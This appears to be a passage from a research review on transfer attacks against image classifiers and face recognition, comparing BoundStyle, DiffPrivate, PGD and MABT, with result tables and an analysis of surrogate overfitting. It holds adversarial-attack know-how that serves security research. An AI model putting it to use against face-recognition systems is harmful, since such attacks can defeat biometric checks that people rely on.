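In *STYLEAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) compared two attacks that alter faces in visible ways, such as changing age or pose, instead of limiting the change to each pixel. Their own attack, BoundStyle, reduces the cosine similarity between the altered face's features and those of another photograph of the same person. DiffPrivate edits the image through a diffusion model (a type of image generator). The researchers used each of seven face-recognition models in turn as the surrogate for attacks on the other six.

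Transfer is the ratio of success on the victim to success on the surrogate, averaged over all pairs of models. The table shows approximate results at the largest edits allowed. The last column multiplies the average white-box success by the average ratio, so it is only a rough estimate.

| Attack | Face dataset | White-box success (%) | Transfer ratio | Implied transfer success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
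| BoundStyle | LFW | 54 | 0.76 | 41 |
| DiffPrivate | LFW | 65 | 0.43 | 28 |
| BoundStyle | VGG-Face | 63 | 0.86 | 54 |
| DiffPrivate | VGG-Face | 84 | 0.68 | 57 |

DiffPrivate is stronger than BoundStyle on the surrogate and has the lower ratio on both datasets, which looks like overfitting. On VGG-Face, though, it probably fools unseen models about as often as BoundStyle, and its ratio is lower mainly because it fools the surrogate much more often.

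To check whether DiffPrivate was overfitting, Shapira and colleagues switched off the rule that stops it once it has fooled the surrogate and ran it on LFW for different numbers of iterations.

| Iterations | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer ratio | 0.533 | 0.572 | 0.541 | 0.560 | 0.577 | 0.610 |

The ratio rose unevenly and was highest at 70 iterations, which also gave the highest white-box success. Because both rose, success on the victim models must have risen too, at least on average. Shapira and colleagues conclude that DiffPrivate transfers less well because of the kind of edits it makes, not how long it runs.

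The transfer test does not rule out that running much longer would hurt transfer. In a separate test on one model, DiffPrivate's white-box success rose from 48% at 50 iterations to 58% at 70, then barely changed up to 250. The transfer test therefore stopped at about the point where more iterations would have added little success on the surrogate, and where overfitting might be easiest to see. DiffPrivate also has no pixel budget, so the result may not apply to ordinary feature attacks.

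### What a success rate near 100% hides

A success rate measures whether the model's answer is wrong, not how wrong it is. The cross-entropy loss on an image is 4.6 if the surrogate gives the correct class a probability of 1%, and 13.8 if the probability is one in a million. Both cases normally count as one success, so an attack's loss on the surrogate could fall by two-thirds without changing its white-box success rate.

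The same change can have a large effect on the victim because many images are close to its class boundary. An image's margin is the highest wrong class score minus the correct one, so the attack succeeds if the margin is positive. Suppose margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 on both models, and a new loss term lowers the average margin on the surrogate but raises it on the victim.

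| Model | Average margin before | Success before (%) | Average margin after | Success after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | 20 | 99.997 | 15 | 99.87 |
| Victim | −2 | 34.5 | −1 | 42.1 |

The surrogate's margin falls by five times as much as the victim's rises. But white-box success drops by only about 0.1 points, or one image in 1,000, while transfer success rises by almost 8 points. Someone who saw only the success rates would conclude that transfer improved with almost no loss of strength against the surrogate.

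The benchmark's surrogate column can therefore miss differences in strength. Three attacks with 100% success on ResNet-50 may have very different losses on that model, and the one that transfers best could have the lowest. CD-MTA's white-box success is well below 100%, so a drop in strength is easier to see. A tester can look for a hidden drop by recording the surrogate's average loss or margin, or by repeating the attack with a budget small enough that it sometimes fails on the surrogate.

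Liu, Guo and Gao (2026) tracked the loss on the surrogate and victim models during an attack in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*. Their baseline was projected gradient descent (PGD) with an output loss, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255). PGD quickly raised the surrogate's loss, but the loss on one victim, Inception-v3, soon levelled off. The later steps mainly raised the surrogate's already high loss.

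Their method, MABT, makes two changes. It shrinks the altered image to 90% of its size and enlarges it again, which removes some fine noise before the image is passed to the surrogate. It also uses three warm-up steps, with three slightly altered copies of the surrogate, to choose a better starting perturbation. The attack then runs for 10 steps, as PGD does.

With more warm-up steps, the surrogate's loss was more tightly limited while Inception-v3's loss kept rising. The overfitting hypothesis predicts this trade-off, which is visible in the loss but could easily go unnoticed in success rates. Average success on 12 victims rose from 15.2% with PGD to 28.6% with MABT. Resizing alone raised it to 20.2%, and the warm-up alone to 20.0%.

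Liu and colleagues also used cosine distance to compare how far the attack moved the features of the surrogate and of four victims. Larger shifts in the surrogate were accompanied by larger shifts in the victims more consistently with MABT than with PGD. A large effect on the surrogate is therefore not a problem if the attack produces it in a way that also affects other models.

Their results support a mild version of the overfitting hypothesis. Under PGD, the victim's loss levelled off instead of falling, so the extra steps did not help but did not undo earlier progress. Liu and colleagues warn that too many warm-up steps may also overfit by favouring directions specific to the surrogate, and they settled on three as a compromise. Both PGD and MABT used an output loss, so the experiment does not show whether a feature loss overfits in the same way.
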